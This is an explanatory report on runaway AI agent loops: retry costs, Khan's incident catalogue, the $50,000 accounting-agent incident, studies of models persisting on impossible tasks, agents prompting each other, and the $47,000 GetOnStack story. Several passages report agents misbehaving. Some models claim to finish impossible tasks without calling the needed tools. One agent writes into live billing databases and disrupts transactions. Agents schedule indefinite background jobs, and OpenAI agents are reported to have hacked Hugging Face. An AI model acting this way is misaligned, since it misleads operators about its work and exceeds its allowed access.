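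In the other case, an assistant appends a corrective prompt after each empty answer. This gives the model a different input each time and some sign of what went wrong, but each correction stays in the context, so a hundred empty answers leave a hundred corrections. If something earlier in the conversation caused the empty answers, that text is still there too.

The two loops run up costs differently. Suppose both start from 10,000 tokens on Fable 5.2 and run 1,000 times. Without caching, the planner costs $80 for resending the same 10,000 tokens, plus $20 for the rejected plans at 500 tokens each. The assistant's empty answers cost almost nothing, but if each correction adds 30 tokens, its input totals 25 million tokens and costs $200 without caching. With caching, the planner is the more expensive loop. It costs about $22, nearly all of it for plans that the program rejected, while the assistant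 costs a little over $5.

Both loops depend on the model producing acceptable text, so neither has an effective bound. A line or two of code could add a counter to limit each loop. Deciding what happens when the counter runs out is harder. If the planner raises a general error, a workflow above it may treat the error as temporary and start the planner again, allowing another full set of attempts with each restart. An error that names the cause ("the model returned 5 plans, none of which parsed") lets the workflow distinguish this failure from a temporary one and stop.

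### How common retry loops are among reported overruns

Khan's June 2026 catalogue is the largest collection of evidence on what such loops cost in practice. It has 110 entries covering 2023 to 2026, drawn from public reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code and track faults. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, each with a quote from a user or maintainer and, if reported, the sum lost. Another 28 are gaps in budget controls that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for missing controls, and 5 are borderline.

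Khan sorts the entries by mechanism into eight clusters. The largest, retry loops, has 27 entries. In a typical entry, a loop spends a few cents per attempt and reaches thousands of dollars before an operator notices. At five cents an attempt, a loop needs 20,000 attempts to spend $1,000. At the 28 seconds per turn that Zhu and colleagues measured, a single agent would need about six and a half days to make that many attempts. Losses of that size therefore suggest that the loops ran unattended for days, much faster than normal, or in many copies at once.

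The count of 27 is rough. Two people sorted the entries independently, and their agreement on clusters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. With eight clusters of similar size, 0.44 would mean that the two raters chose the same cluster for only about half the entries. Khan calls the clusters exploratory, and retry loops are not among the two that Khan names as reliably identified, which are costs that users could not see and extra costs from images and other media.

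Some disagreement is probably inevitable, because one incident can fit several clusters. If a tool fails, the model retries, the context grows and the framework has no spending cap, one rater might file the incident under retries and the other under the missing cap. The raters agreed much more closely on the simpler question of whether an entry was a confirmed incident, a gap, a request or a borderline case, with a kappa of 0.84.

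The catalogue can't show how common these failures are among all agents. Khan searched for overruns, so the collection leaves out retry loops that ended harmlessly, and nobody knows how many of those there were for each costly one. It is also a convenience sample, in which popular projects attract more reports and closed commercial platforms do not appear. It does establish that the same failure has occurred independently in many projects, since the entries come from 21 frameworks and related projects. It also shows that the company running the agent pays for the overrun, while the people who could add a limit to the framework do not.

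### The accounting agent

The most expensive retry loop with published details happened inside a company, so a search of public fault reports would not have found it. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, described it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) used it as the headline of a news story about the report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it at length in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

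Churchill recounts an incident, involving no attacker, at a global financial-services provider that used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, a damaged version of the marker databases use for missing data. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 calls and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

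This was a permanent failure treated as a temporary one. Repeating the formatting call could not repair the damaged record, and each new correction failed for the same reason.

The figures look odd, because $50,000 for 15,000 calls is about $3.33 a call, which is very high for a model. On Fable 5.2, $3.33 would buy about 417,000 tokens of uncached input or about 83,000 tokens of output. With caching, rereading even a full million-token context costs only about 20 cents. An older, more expensive model would reach $3.33 with less text, but it would still have to process a very long prompt on every call.

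The speed is also hard to explain. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second, and no model can process 400,000 tokens and reply in a quarter of a second. At 28 seconds a turn, about 117 loops would have had to run in parallel. Together they would have sent more than 100 million tokens a minute, which most customers' rate limits would probably have blocked.

A more likely explanation is that many of the calls did not go to a model. Churchill mentions "high-cost API calls" and cloud charges, and an *API* is any interface through which one program uses another. Some cloud databases charge by the amount of data scanned, so one query over a large ledger can cost several dollars. Layered retries would then explain the speed. If each correction by the agent set off 27 requests, 15,000 calls would come from about 556 corrections, or one every six or seven seconds, which a single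 agent could manage. This is only a guess, since Churchill gives no breakdown of the calls, but it matters for prevention because a cap on model tokens would have missed most of the spending if the money went on database queries.

Churchill concludes that an agent should "fail closed", meaning it should stop and call a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve. That is sound for a corrupted ledger entry. As a general rule, it would give up one of the main benefits of using an agent, its ability to recover from errors, because the model often can't tell in advance which errors it can resolve. A limit on the number of corrections per record would have stopped this loop within minutes and still let the agent recover from other errors.

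A test with one corrupted null and a formatting tool set to fail every time would have reproduced the conditions that started the loop. Software testers have long fed programs damaged records and broken tools in this way to see what happens. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault, because nobody attacked the agent, which is true of tests that only imitate attackers.

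## Why the model itself keeps going

In most of the loops described so far, the model could have ended the run by replying without a tool call. The accounting agent, for example, could have reported the damaged record after a few failed corrections, but it requested thousands more calls instead.

The best evidence on why models keep going comes from impossible tasks, which they often continue to attempt, sometimes after correctly identifying the obstacle. Experiments also show that repetition and errors in the context lead to more repetition and errors, but mostly in small models. Training probably contributes too, because it tends to reward persistence, but companies publish little about how they train their commercial models.

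### Repetition within a single reply

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the program picks one. When a setting called *temperature* is zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones. The text so far includes the model's own output, so writing a phrase can make the model more likely to repeat it.

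In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this ends in a loop. They gave problems from a US high-school mathematics contest to nine open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if the same passage appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, every model looped on some problems. In one family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) looped in 76% of responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Harder problems usually caused more looping. Another small model looped in 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones.

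One explanation is that going back may be easier for a model to learn than going forward. Suppose that, at some point in a puzzle, 70% of the training examples take the correct next step and 30% start again. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it divides the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Starting again keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable choice, so it starts again every time, even though most of its training examples moved forward.

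Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, and the models looped. They later found a fault in this training and reran the training, but only some details changed, not the main conclusions. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping but didn't teach the models the correct step. In one version of the puzzle, responses at high temperature were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

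A model can also make the same mistake each time it returns to the same decision. One model had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. It repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again.

Once a model starts repeating a passage, the probability that it will do so again tends to rise with each repetition, as researchers had already observed in earlier language models. In the puzzle, Pipis and colleagues could produce this effect by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop.

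These experiments are only indirect evidence about agents. A loop within one reply ends at the maximum reply length, so it wastes at most one long output. Most providers also recommend running reasoning models at a temperature high enough to avoid such loops. In an agent loop, each turn adds a tool result, which may break the pattern. But if a tool returns the same error every time, the context becomes repetitive in much the same way.

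In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used an open model with 30 billion parameters to run a 16-step analysis of crayfish DNA. Their program watched for identical tool calls and detected 14 loops in six sessions. A message telling the model to stop and write its summary ended 12 of them, so the model could usually stop but needed a prompt to do so. In six other cases, the model used up its limit of 200 tool calls on a step it had already completed.

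### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can get stuck without repeating itself exactly, by making a different mistake on each turn. Mistakes in the context seem to make further mistakes more likely.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn it sees one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They judged only whether the latest addition was correct, so an old error could not by itself make a later answer wrong.

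The models made more errors when the history contained more errors. Very large models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they also got worse as it contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that the model is continuing the pattern it sees, as its early training taught it to do.

Letting the model reason before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models with this "thinking" mode switched on stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained to get answers right as well as to continue text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so they approached each turn afresh. Most current agents use models that reason, so this result weakens the case that self-conditioning explains runaway loops in general.

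A later experiment found a related effect in an agent. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. They paused runs partway, inserted up to three failed commands with their error messages, and let the agent continue. The insertions didn't change the household or the number of actions the agent had left. For comparison, they also inserted neutral turns of the same length.

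Inserting three failed turns into the history lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, while inserting three neutral turns lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. So about two-thirds of the drop came from the extra text and a third from the text being about failure. Deleting one real failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. This is good evidence of a modest effect, but it comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, in one environment.

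The gap is much larger in ordinary runs, where nobody edits the history. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed commands and in 6.7% of runs where failures filled at least 40% of the context. Most of that gap probably has other causes, since hard tasks produce both more errors and fewer successes.

Neither study counted extra turns directly. Errors still matter for runaway loops because an agent that makes more of them takes longer to finish and may never reach the reply that ends the run. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never had the information to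 avoid it.

Deleting failures from the context may lead the agent to repeat them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning both the context and the environment to an earlier state while keeping some information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models.

### Carrying on with impossible tasks

Bai and colleagues suggest that coding agents spend extra tokens on unsolved problems because they can't recognise an unsolvable task, but their data don't test this. Human developers had fixed all of these problems, so a model wasn't necessarily wrong to keep trying. The models that used the most tokens on unsolved problems also used the most on solved ones, so part of the difference between models is that some use more tokens whether or not they solve the problem.

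Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this by making tasks impossible. They ran three models on existing benchmarks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. An agent asked to take a payment, for example, might have no payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible. The researchers then told each of nine models to judge first whether the task was feasible and to reply "STOP" if it wasn't. The table shows results for five of the nine.

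| Model | Share of impossible tasks on which it continued | Average tokens when it stopped | Average tokens when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Cheng and colleagues think the way each company trains its models affects whether they stop more than size does. Larger Qwen models stopped more reliably, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than the 70-billion version, tending to offer partial answers and alternatives instead of stopping. Reasoning helped two mid-sized Qwen models but slightly hurt the largest, which sometimes suggested outside services to try when it should have stopped.

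The study shows that models often miss a reason to stop, but not that they then loop for hours. Even the runs that continued used only a few thousand tokens, which would cost cents. The researchers also looked at 100 cases in which a model seemed to complete an impossible task, and in 91 of them it had given an answer without calling any of the tools it needed.

A model can also recognise an obstacle and still fail to respond properly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks with a hidden or stated obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The model identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%) but responded properly in only 26 (40.6%). A proper response meant abandoning the task in the agreed way, giving the correct reason and not inventing a result.

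The 44-point gap overstates how often the model knew a task was impossible and kept working, because a run also failed this test if the model stopped but gave the wrong reason. The gap does show that an agent may not act on a warning in its own output. Both studies also gave the models explicit instructions for stopping, and agents without such instructions might do worse.

Planning first seems to help. When Cheng and colleagues had one model plan and another carry out the plan, the share of impossible tasks on which the agents continued fell to between 2.6% and 19.6% across eight pairings. The planner has to list the tools a task needs before the other model uses them, so a missing tool is easier to notice.

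### What the extra work achieves

Longer runs don't necessarily produce better results. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The most expensive runs were the most repetitive, but this doesn't prove that repetition caused the failures, because an early mistake could have led to both more rereading and a wrong answer.

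Repetition was also common in runs that succeeded. On the problems that every model solved, about half of the file actions by Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 returned to a file the model had already viewed or edited. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 repeated themselves less and used fewer tokens. A rule that stopped an agent whenever it reopened a file would therefore end many useful runs.

Models are also bad at predicting how much work a task will take. Bai and colleagues asked each agent to inspect a problem and forecast its token use before trying to solve it. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for only about 15% of the variation between runs. Forecasts of input tokens, which make up most of the bill, were generally worse. The forecasts were usually too low and barely rose even when actual use reached millions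 of tokens.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2's forecast used less than 6% as many tokens as the task.

The study measured only forecasts made before the work began, so it doesn't show whether the model uses such an estimate while it works. Without that evidence, the study can't establish that agents overspend because they expect to finish soon.

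### How training and instructions reward persistence

Companies have often told their models to keep going. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* suggests that developers who want a more independent agent tell it to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". This leaves the model with no acceptable way to finish if the query can't be resolved. The guide also suggests wording for a less independent agent that lets the model move on even if its answer might not be fully correct.

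OpenAI had a good reason to tell GPT-4.1 to persist. Its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* reports that three instructions together raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. One told the model to persist, another to look things up with tools instead of guessing, and the third to plan before each tool call. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so the persistence instruction may account for only part of the gain.

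Training can reward persistence even if nobody tells the model to keep going. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour in its better-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the task succeeds, stopping early scores the same as failing. Another turn doesn't lower the score and might lead to success, so the model never gains by stopping. A successful run with forty failed tool calls also scores as high as a successful run with none.

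Results from Wang and colleagues fit this account. They tested this training on six combinations of model and task, and in all six, failed actions took up a larger share of the context than before training. The increases were mostly small, such as from 6.7% to 8.7% for Qwen3-8B in the simulated household. When they also rewarded the model for making valid tool calls, that share fell to 2.8%, and success rose from 31.2% to 41.2%. It is uncertain whether commercial models learn to persist in the same way, because their developers may already penalise wasted turns.

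### Models that stop too early

Persistence also lets agents finish long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods, which disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and often kept trying at obstacles where earlier models had stopped. A strict limit on failed attempts might have stopped the model before it found the disproof.

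A model can also start a retry loop by stopping too early and wrongly reporting failure. The model that Guo and colleagues used for DNA analysis sometimes kept going after it had finished, but nine times it stopped and reported failure when its work was valid. Their program checked the files and overruled the model. Without that check, a workflow would have repeated finished steps.

Chen and colleagues tried to teach an agent when to stop by automatically adjusting the instructions and program around GPT-5.5. When they rewarded only correct stopping, the agent went from properly handling 45.3% of impossible command-line tasks to 93.8%, measured on the tasks they had used for tuning. This agent succeeded on 55.6% of feasible tasks and wrongly abandoned 4.4%. An agent rewarded for both stopping and finishing succeeded on 63.7% of feasible tasks and wrongly abandoned 0.7%.

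In a second setting, retail customer service, rewarding the agent only for stopping correctly cut its success on new feasible tasks from 59.4% to 28.1% and did not improve its results on new impossible ones. The agent formally abandoned none of the feasible tasks, so it must have failed them in other ways. These figures are imprecise because there were only 32 tasks, each run once, but the drop is large enough to suggest that developers should test an agent on both kinds of task before making it quicker to stop.

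### Whether newer models behave differently

Newer models have improved in some ways and become more persistent in others. GPT-5.5 continued least often of the nine models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and reasoning appears to protect against at least one form of error feedback. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* notes that GPT-5.2 takes more tool actions than GPT-5.1 in interactive use. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and tokens for it.

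None of the experiments in this section tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may loop or wrongly continue more or less often than the models tested. Old instructions may also affect newer models differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every instruction from older prompts, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. An instruction to keep going until everything is resolved is an obvious one to reconsider.

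## How two agents keep each other going

An agent working alone stops when the model replies without requesting a tool. When two agents exchange messages, the program may deliver that reply to the other agent, which treats it as a new request and starts work. Two agents that would each stop on their own can therefore keep each other running indefinitely. Researchers can easily cause this on purpose, but there is little good evidence on how often it happens by accident. The figures in the best-known story about it are inconsistent.

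### How one agent's ending becomes the other's beginning

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for running teams of agents. Each agent has its own context and a queue of events, which are tasks or messages from other agents. When an event arrives, the program adds it to the agent's context, calls the model and runs the tools it requests until the model has nothing more to do. The agent then sits idle until the next event. Any message it sent while working becomes an event in another agent's queue and sets that agent running in the same way.

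A run ends when every queue is empty, when a time limit expires or, in one mode, after a set number of rounds. Only the time and round limits reliably bound a run, because two agents that always answer each other never empty their queues. This can happen without either agent malfunctioning, since each receives what looks like a reasonable request and its developers trained it to answer requests.

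Whether two agents keep each other going depends largely on whether they can stay silent. In this program, an agent has to call a tool to send a message, so it can finish its work without triggering another agent. Other programs post whatever the model writes, so even "I have nothing to add" goes out as a message.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had no way to leave a conversation. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and their own virtual machines. During one argument, an agent named Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, then replied to the next person who addressed it. People wrote those messages, but messages from another agent could have had the same effect. The software let an agent stay silent only when a scheduled background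 check found nothing to do. The agent then output a set phrase, which the program discarded. A similar phrase for chat messages would let an agent end a conversation.

### The expected number of replies

Suppose agent A sends an opening message. B answers each message from A with probability b, and A answers each message from B with probability a. B's first reply has probability b. A can answer only if B replied, so A's first reply has probability ab. B's second reply has probability ab·b, A's second has probability (ab)², and so on. Each round of two replies is ab times as likely as the round before it, so the expected number of replies after the opening message is

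(b + ab)(1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = b(1 + a)/(1 − ab)

| Chance that A answers | Chance that B answers | Expected replies | Chance of at least 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 | almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 0.003% |
| 100% | 90% | 18 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 99 | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | no end | 100% |

Raising each agent's chance of replying from 90% to 99% makes the average exchange eleven times as long. A developer would also find it hard to tell 99% from 100% in a short test. After 20 replies, 82% of exchanges at 99% will still be going, as will every exchange at 100%.

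An exchange between two agents stays short if one of them often doesn't reply. If B answers only half the time, the expected number of replies is 2, even if A always answers. A developer who controls only one of the agents can therefore still keep the exchange short.

Longer exchanges also cost more per reply, because each call resends the conversation so far. If each agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each message is 300 tokens, 9 replies take 58,500 input tokens, while 99 replies take about 2 million, 34 times as many.

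The formula assumes that the chances of a reply stay the same. If they rise as the exchange grows, the expected number of replies can become infinite even though no single reply is certain. Suppose the chance of stopping is 1 in 10 at the first reply, 1 in 11 at the second, 1 in 12 at the third, and so on. Every exchange still ends eventually, but 8% of them reach 100 replies, and the average number of replies is infinite. If the chance of stopping instead starts at 10% and halves with each reply, 81% of exchanges never end.

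In real exchanges, the chance that an agent stops replying could rise or fall as the conversation goes on. Two agents that have finished their task may have less to say, which would make silence more likely. But models tend to continue the patterns in their context, so a long run of quick replies could make another reply more likely. The agents may also find new tasks as they talk.

### Common forms of mutual prompting

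In a common arrangement, one agent writes drafts and another checks them. The checker returns comments and the writer revises. Each revision contains some new text, in which the checker may find new problems. A checker that approves one draft in five will read five on average, and the loop never ends if no draft can satisfy it.

One task from Srinivasan and colleagues shows how this could happen. A team of agents had to build a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the patients had sepsis and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first goal, brings the average to $1,445.

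In some versions of the experiment, a coder had to keep revising its part until a reviewer approved it. A reviewer that insisted on both goals would never have approved. Enough reviewers did approve for the study to produce results, but the researchers excluded runs that hit the time limit, so the results can't show how often a review would have continued indefinitely.

Two agents can also pass a task back and forth. Suppose a customer wants a refund because a software upgrade failed. The billing agent has instructions to send technical faults to the support agent, which has instructions to send refunds to billing. Each agent follows its instructions, and every handover succeeds as a tool call, so the log contains no errors. If the handover includes only the customer's request, both agents treat the case as new each time. Attaching a list of the agents that have already had the case would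 let them notice the loop.

*What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other*, a blog post, describes a planning agent that kept revising its plan. The post attributes the problem to the team's assumption that the process always settles when agents escalate problems to one another. Among other limits, the team added a waiting period after the planner revises a step, during which it can't revise any step in the same workflow.

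Requests for clarification can also loop when neither agent has the missing fact. A research agent asks a data agent for a company's sales, and the data agent asks which year. The research agent's task doesn't specify a year, so it asks which one would be most suitable. The data agent replies that this depends on the purpose of the research. Only the user can decide, and neither agent has a way to ask them. A rule against asking questions would remove the loop, but the agents would then have to guess and could guess wrong.

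Two agents can keep exchanging courtesies after the work is finished. A thanks B, B offers further help, and A promises to be in touch. The messages are short, but each call also processes the context again. With a context of 50,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, a thank-you costs about 1 cent if the context is cached and 40 cents if it isn't.

### How email programs avoid answering each other

Email programs had this problem long before language models did. Suppose Ana emails Ben and then goes on holiday with an automatic out-of-office reply turned on. Ben is away too, so his program answers her message with its own out-of-office notice. Her program replies to that notice, his replies to hers, and so on. Both programs always reply, so a and b are both 1.

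*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standards document (RFC 3834), sets out rules to prevent this. An automatic reply should carry the label "Auto-Submitted" in the technical information at the top of the message, and programs should not automatically answer a message with that label. Ana's program therefore ignores Ben's notice. In the reply model, the rule sets a to zero, so the exchange ends after one reply.

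Moore also recommends that a program send the same notice to the same person at most once in several days, with seven days as the default. This limits the damage if Ben's program omits the label. Ana's program answers Ben's notice, but Ben's program has already sent her one that week, so the exchange ends after two replies. An automatic reply can also have an empty return address, and other programs must not respond to a message that has one.

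A program can follow these rules without understanding a message or deciding whether the conversation is useful. The rules work only if software makers follow them, and Moore acknowledges that they can't stop every attack, because anyone can forge an email address.

Agents can't adopt the rule against answering automatic messages unchanged, because many of them exist to answer other programs. A limit on replies to the same sender would still work, as would a type of message, such as "task closed", that agents never answer. The limit would have to count messages instead of looking for identical ones, because a model, unlike an out-of-office program, may word each reply differently.

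Moore also describes a worse fault, called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several others. If every message triggered two replies, the tenth round alone would contain 1,024 messages.

### Two agents that talked for nine days

Shapira and colleagues began studying loops after a false alarm. Two of their agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and the agents' owner panicked and took one down. The researchers later found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

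They then tried four ways to create a loop on purpose, two of which involved only Ash. In one, Ash monitored its files for changes and stopped after about three minutes. In the other, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

The other two attempts paired Ash with an agent named Flux. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. When a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It started posting its source code so that it and the supposed copy could compare. Ash identified the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

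In the last attempt, the researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for Ash's messages.

The instruction brought each agent's chance of replying close to 1, so the experiment shows that agents can follow such an instruction for days, but not that they would fall into the pattern without being told to. It also shows that an outsider needs little access to start such a loop, since the researcher who gave the instruction did not own the agents.

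The nine-day exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly half of what a coding agent rereads in a typical turn. Even if every token were output, it would cost only $2.40 at Fable 5.2's prices. Two agents that exchange few messages can therefore run for a long time at almost no cost.

A definite goal may make it easier for agents to stop. Another pair, running on Claude Opus 4.6, exchanged messages to work out how one of them could download a research paper. They tried several methods before an alternative link worked. The successful download showed them that they were done, whereas Ash and Flux had no such test.

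### When nobody is responsible for the whole

In a pair of agents, often neither is responsible for ending the exchange. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents can lose track of responsibility in this way, although their study was about safety rather than how agents stop. They compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, in which every agent ran on the same Claude model.

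On the sepsis task, the teams' programs caught fewer cases than those built by single agents, by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, but for much less of the gap on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles.

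Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system helped more, especially when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. This suggests making one agent responsible for deciding when a team should stop, but the study did not test that. That agent could also decide wrongly, so the team would still need a limit outside the model.

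### What MAST adds

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed MAST, a classification of how multi-agent systems fail. *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the Berkeley study covered 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%.

Two MAST categories are relevant to runaway loops. In "step repetition", an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress. In "unaware of termination conditions", it fails to recognise that the task is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST to classify failures in its own agents, lists these at 15.7% and 12.4%. It presents the percentages as results from its own runs, but they probably come from the Berkeley study, because the paper's figure for misalignment between agents, 32.3%, matches the one Goryachev gives for that study.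 If so, the two categories account for 28% of the failures the Berkeley study recorded.

That figure does not measure how many failures involved agents keeping each other going. A single agent can repeat a step without prompting from another, and an agent that repeats a step twice may stop long before it wastes much money. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* also found step repetition in 71% of successful runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of failed ones, so repetition alone was not a sign of failure.

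MAST also lists not asking for clarification as a failure, at 6.8% in the same set of percentages. Stopping agents from asking questions could therefore replace a clarification loop with another known problem.

The Berkeley researchers studied systems whose agents shared a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that agents repeat steps only when they share a process in this way, not when each has its own context. That seems too strong, because separate contexts can hide repetition without preventing it, as one developer found in May 2026.

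### An overnight loop of new sessions

*400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, by the developer nerudek_vibecoder, describes a system of four agents that communicated over a network. One of them, the orchestrator, sent a welcome message and setup documents to each new agent it found. A new agent with an unstable connection kept disappearing and reappearing, and the orchestrator welcomed it again each time. A small program called a bridge forwarded each welcome to the agent software, which opened a new session, loaded all its startup instructions, processed the message and closed the session.

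Each session started with a fresh context, which held no record that the model had already answered the same message. The token limit didn't stop the loop because it applied to each session separately. Every session stayed within the limit, but the loop ran through thousands of calls across many sessions. When the developer killed the bridge, the operating system automatically restarted it.

The reply model doesn't fit this loop well. According to the developer, the orchestrator sent a new welcome each time the network connection dropped and returned, so it would have kept sending them even if it had never received an answer. The main fix was to make the bridge ignore repeats of a welcome for a set time. This resembles Moore's limit on out-of-office notices, and it worked because the welcomes were identical.

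The post reports 5,080 requests and about 400 million input tokens in roughly 15 hours. At the rate it gives, one welcome every 60 to 90 seconds, there would be only 600 to 900 welcomes in that time, so each one probably led to six to eight model calls. Some of the tokens may have come from normal work, because the total includes everything the system used on the first day. The developer says a heavy day normally takes about 100 million.

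The bill was only $22.97, because the system ran on a cheap model from DeepSeek. The developer estimates that the same loop would have cost about $1,245 on Claude Sonnet, but that assumes no caching. The requests arrived about every 11 seconds on average, and each session began with the same startup text, so caching could have cut that estimate to as little as $165.

### The $47,000 story

The most widely repeated story about agents prompting each other comes from GetOnStack, a company developing a platform for running multi-agent systems. In the company's account, as summarised in ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), four agents researched market data for users. One asked another for help, which asked it for clarification, and the two continued for 11 days before anyone noticed. ZenML puts the total cost at $47,000 over four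 weeks, with weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400.

Those four bills add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 unexplained. Another eight days at the fourth week's rate would roughly make up the difference. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a summary by Data Party THU, is compatible with those extra days because it gives $47,000 as the cost by the time the team shut the system down and doesn't say that this happened in week four, but ZenML's version rules them out.

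The length of the loop is also unclear. If it ran for the last 11 days of the four weeks, it could explain the high bills in weeks three and four, but not the sevenfold rise between weeks one and two. More users or a different fault could have caused that rise. GetOnStack also describes agents that loaded entire sets of documentation for every request, which cost $1,350 a day instead of the expected $30.

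The accounts also disagree about how the team found out. Data Party THU writes that the team watched the bill climb from week to week. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, and Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, both write that nobody knew until the bill arrived.

Retellings have also added detail. Anhaia notes that the original article refers only to "four LangChain agents" (LangChain is a toolkit for building agents), and that a later news report gave them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. Anhaia then describes the verifying agent repeatedly asking for clarification of "section 3.2", a detail missing from ZenML's much longer summary. Goryachev calls the story a documented incident and adds that the task should have taken an afternoon. The retellings all go back to one company's account, so having several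 of them doesn't make it more reliable.

GetOnStack also had a commercial reason to tell the story. ZenML points out that the article promotes GetOnStack's platform, and that ordinary engineering practices could have prevented many of the problems it describes. Anhaia's retelling ends with an advertisement for a book about agents. This doesn't mean the incident didn't happen, but a dramatic figure helps sell both products.

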